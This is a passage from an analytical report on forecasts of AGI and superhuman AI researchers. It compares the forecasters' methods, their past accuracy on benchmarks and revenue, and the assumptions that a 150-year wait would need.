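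The largest change came after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The model was designed to estimate AI's effect on the pace of progress more conservatively, and its estimates were too low.

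They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in AI capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
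| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues all concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

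The methods agree closely, but most of them depend on data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which would be much weaker evidence for 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thought forecasters should have made much of this adjustment months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along.

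### Erdil and Patel

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has one of the later forecasts among people who follow AI closely. In a 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Cotra, he expected that AI would be able to do nearly all remote work in about 40 years. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving rapidly on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. For that to cause an explosion, AI would have to become many factors of ten more efficient with the same resources. Erdil does not think there is enough evidence to be confident of this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. This is the compute bottleneck again, and the studies of how well labour can replace computing power are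 consistent with both views.

Erdil has also argued that revenue is the most reliable trend to extrapolate, because an impressive AI may still be unable to do most jobs. This is a good objection to forecasts based on benchmarks, but current revenue growth does not suggest a long wait. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, to $30.4 billion. American workers earn roughly $20 trillion a year, or about 660 times as much. Revenue would match those earnings in about four years if it kept growing at that rate, and in just over nine years if it only doubled each year. It would take 150 years if growth averaged 4.4% a year.

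Unlike most sceptics, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is what happened in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI made this progress without showing much ability to pose deep questions or invent new theories. He thinks that weakness will matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works. A system that patiently tries and combines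 thousands of existing ideas could therefore be even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while testing a training method at full size can take months on thousands of chips. So Patel's argument is good evidence that AI will produce useful ideas for AI research, but weaker evidence that it will be able to test them quickly.

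Many of Patel's readers were unconvinced. One, who used AI at work every day, objected that this was "not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job, and that today's models could not take over all office work. His forecast depends on automated research removing those weaknesses.

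### Who still expects a wait of a century

Few forecasters now publish dates for AGI that are more than a century away. Hanson is the best-known exception. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he writes that AGI "probably won't be here until 2150" and that economic growth will then become astronomical.

In 1983 he read about dramatic demonstrations of AI, concluded that machines were close to outthinking people, and left graduate school for Silicon Valley. He was wrong, and he points out that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He also thinks people underestimate the task because their own minds feel simple to them. According to AI Impacts, he expects progress to come in many small steps, so human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without a lot of warning.

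Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust demonstrations, but the current evidence also includes tens of billions of dollars in revenue and the code that AI writes at leading companies, which earlier waves of excitement did not produce. Hanson's argument about warning is also weaker than it used to be. If progress comes in small steps, AI systems should become steadily more useful and take over a growing share of research in the years before human-level AI, and AI companies now report this.

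Hanson's date also falls before 2161, so he does not support a 150-year wait even for AGI. His longest estimates are for AI that people program or train. He has also written at length about emulations, which are scanned human brains run as software, and he thinks they may well come first. The economy could then double every month or so, and AI research would speed up with it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) gives no date for an intelligence explosion but disputes the basis for forecasts of an early one. El Louadi argues that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody has observed an AI that keeps improving itself, and people still came up with every major new design. Performance has improved smoothly as developers added computing power. Between 2021 and 2025, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on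 the MMLU general-knowledge test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

The last figure is weak evidence because MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. The point about self-improvement was fair in November 2025, but it could not show whether an explosion was two years or two centuries away, because in both cases AI would show little self-improvement until it could do a large share of the research. A year later, METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is the kind of evidence El Louadi thought was missing. But people still run that research, so it is not yet the self-sustaining process that Good described.

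### How the forecasts have scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the specific predictions in their scenario "AI 2027" in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The measures behind that average differed widely. At the time, they estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November, the estimate based on METR's study put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change must come from the difficulty of measuring research speed, because Anthropic's progress is unlikely to have changed so much in nine months.

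A broader test comes from a survey in which 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
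| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters' predictions were close for most benchmarks but far too low for revenue. Half of the forecasters expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, so scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain why they underestimated revenue.

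But their good record of predicting benchmark scores is not strong evidence that human-level AI will arrive by 2030. Epoch AI found that people who expected it by then scored about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the same result, and adds that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much further AI has to go after passing the tests.

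Forecasters also react strongly to recent news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* explains why many moved their AGI dates further into the future that year. The new reasoning models were much better at mathematics and coding, but these gains did not carry over to tasks such as booking a flight. Then coding agents improved sharply. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his opinion within two months. Forecasters were already moving their dates earlier again before Wiblin published his explanation of the later dates.

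These swings are a good reason not to trust a forecast of any particular year. But the leading forecasts have shifted by a few years at a time, and a 150-year wait would require an error dozens of times as large.

### What would make the median wait 150 years

The table shows how much each method's main assumption would have to change to put its milestone 150 years away. The milestones range from fully automated coding to 20% economic growth.

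| What the forecast extrapolates | Recent or original value | Value that gives a 150-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in capital's share of income (Nordhaus) | 0.47 points a year | 0.27 points a year |
| Share of the distance covered in 20 years (Hanson) | 5–10% | 12% |
| Chance of AGI in the first year of trying (Davidson, counting years) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 81 |
| Growth in effective compute (Cotra's evolution estimate) | More than tenfold a year | 24% a year |
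| Doubling time of the 80% time horizon (AI Futures Project) | 4 months | 16 years |
| Growth in AI companies' revenue (compared with American pay) | 4.8-fold a year | 4.4% a year |

Hanson's method and the simplest version of Davidson's already give waits of more than 150 years. Both count the years that have passed without adjusting for how much more work and computing power now go into each year. The last three methods in the table track quantities that have been growing quickly, and they give a wait of 150 years only if that growth almost stops.

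Growth this fast will slow at some point. AI Futures Project staff expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years, which gives their model a long tail of late dates. If nobody has automated AI research by the time spending levels off, the remaining progress could take decades. For it to take 150 years, both hardware and software would have to barely improve for most of that time.

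Deliberate delay has little effect in these models unless it is severe. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to test the waiting period that Amodei had suggested. It delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. None of the forecasting models predicts whether governments will ban the research altogether, so a ban could make even a very accurate one wrong by a century.
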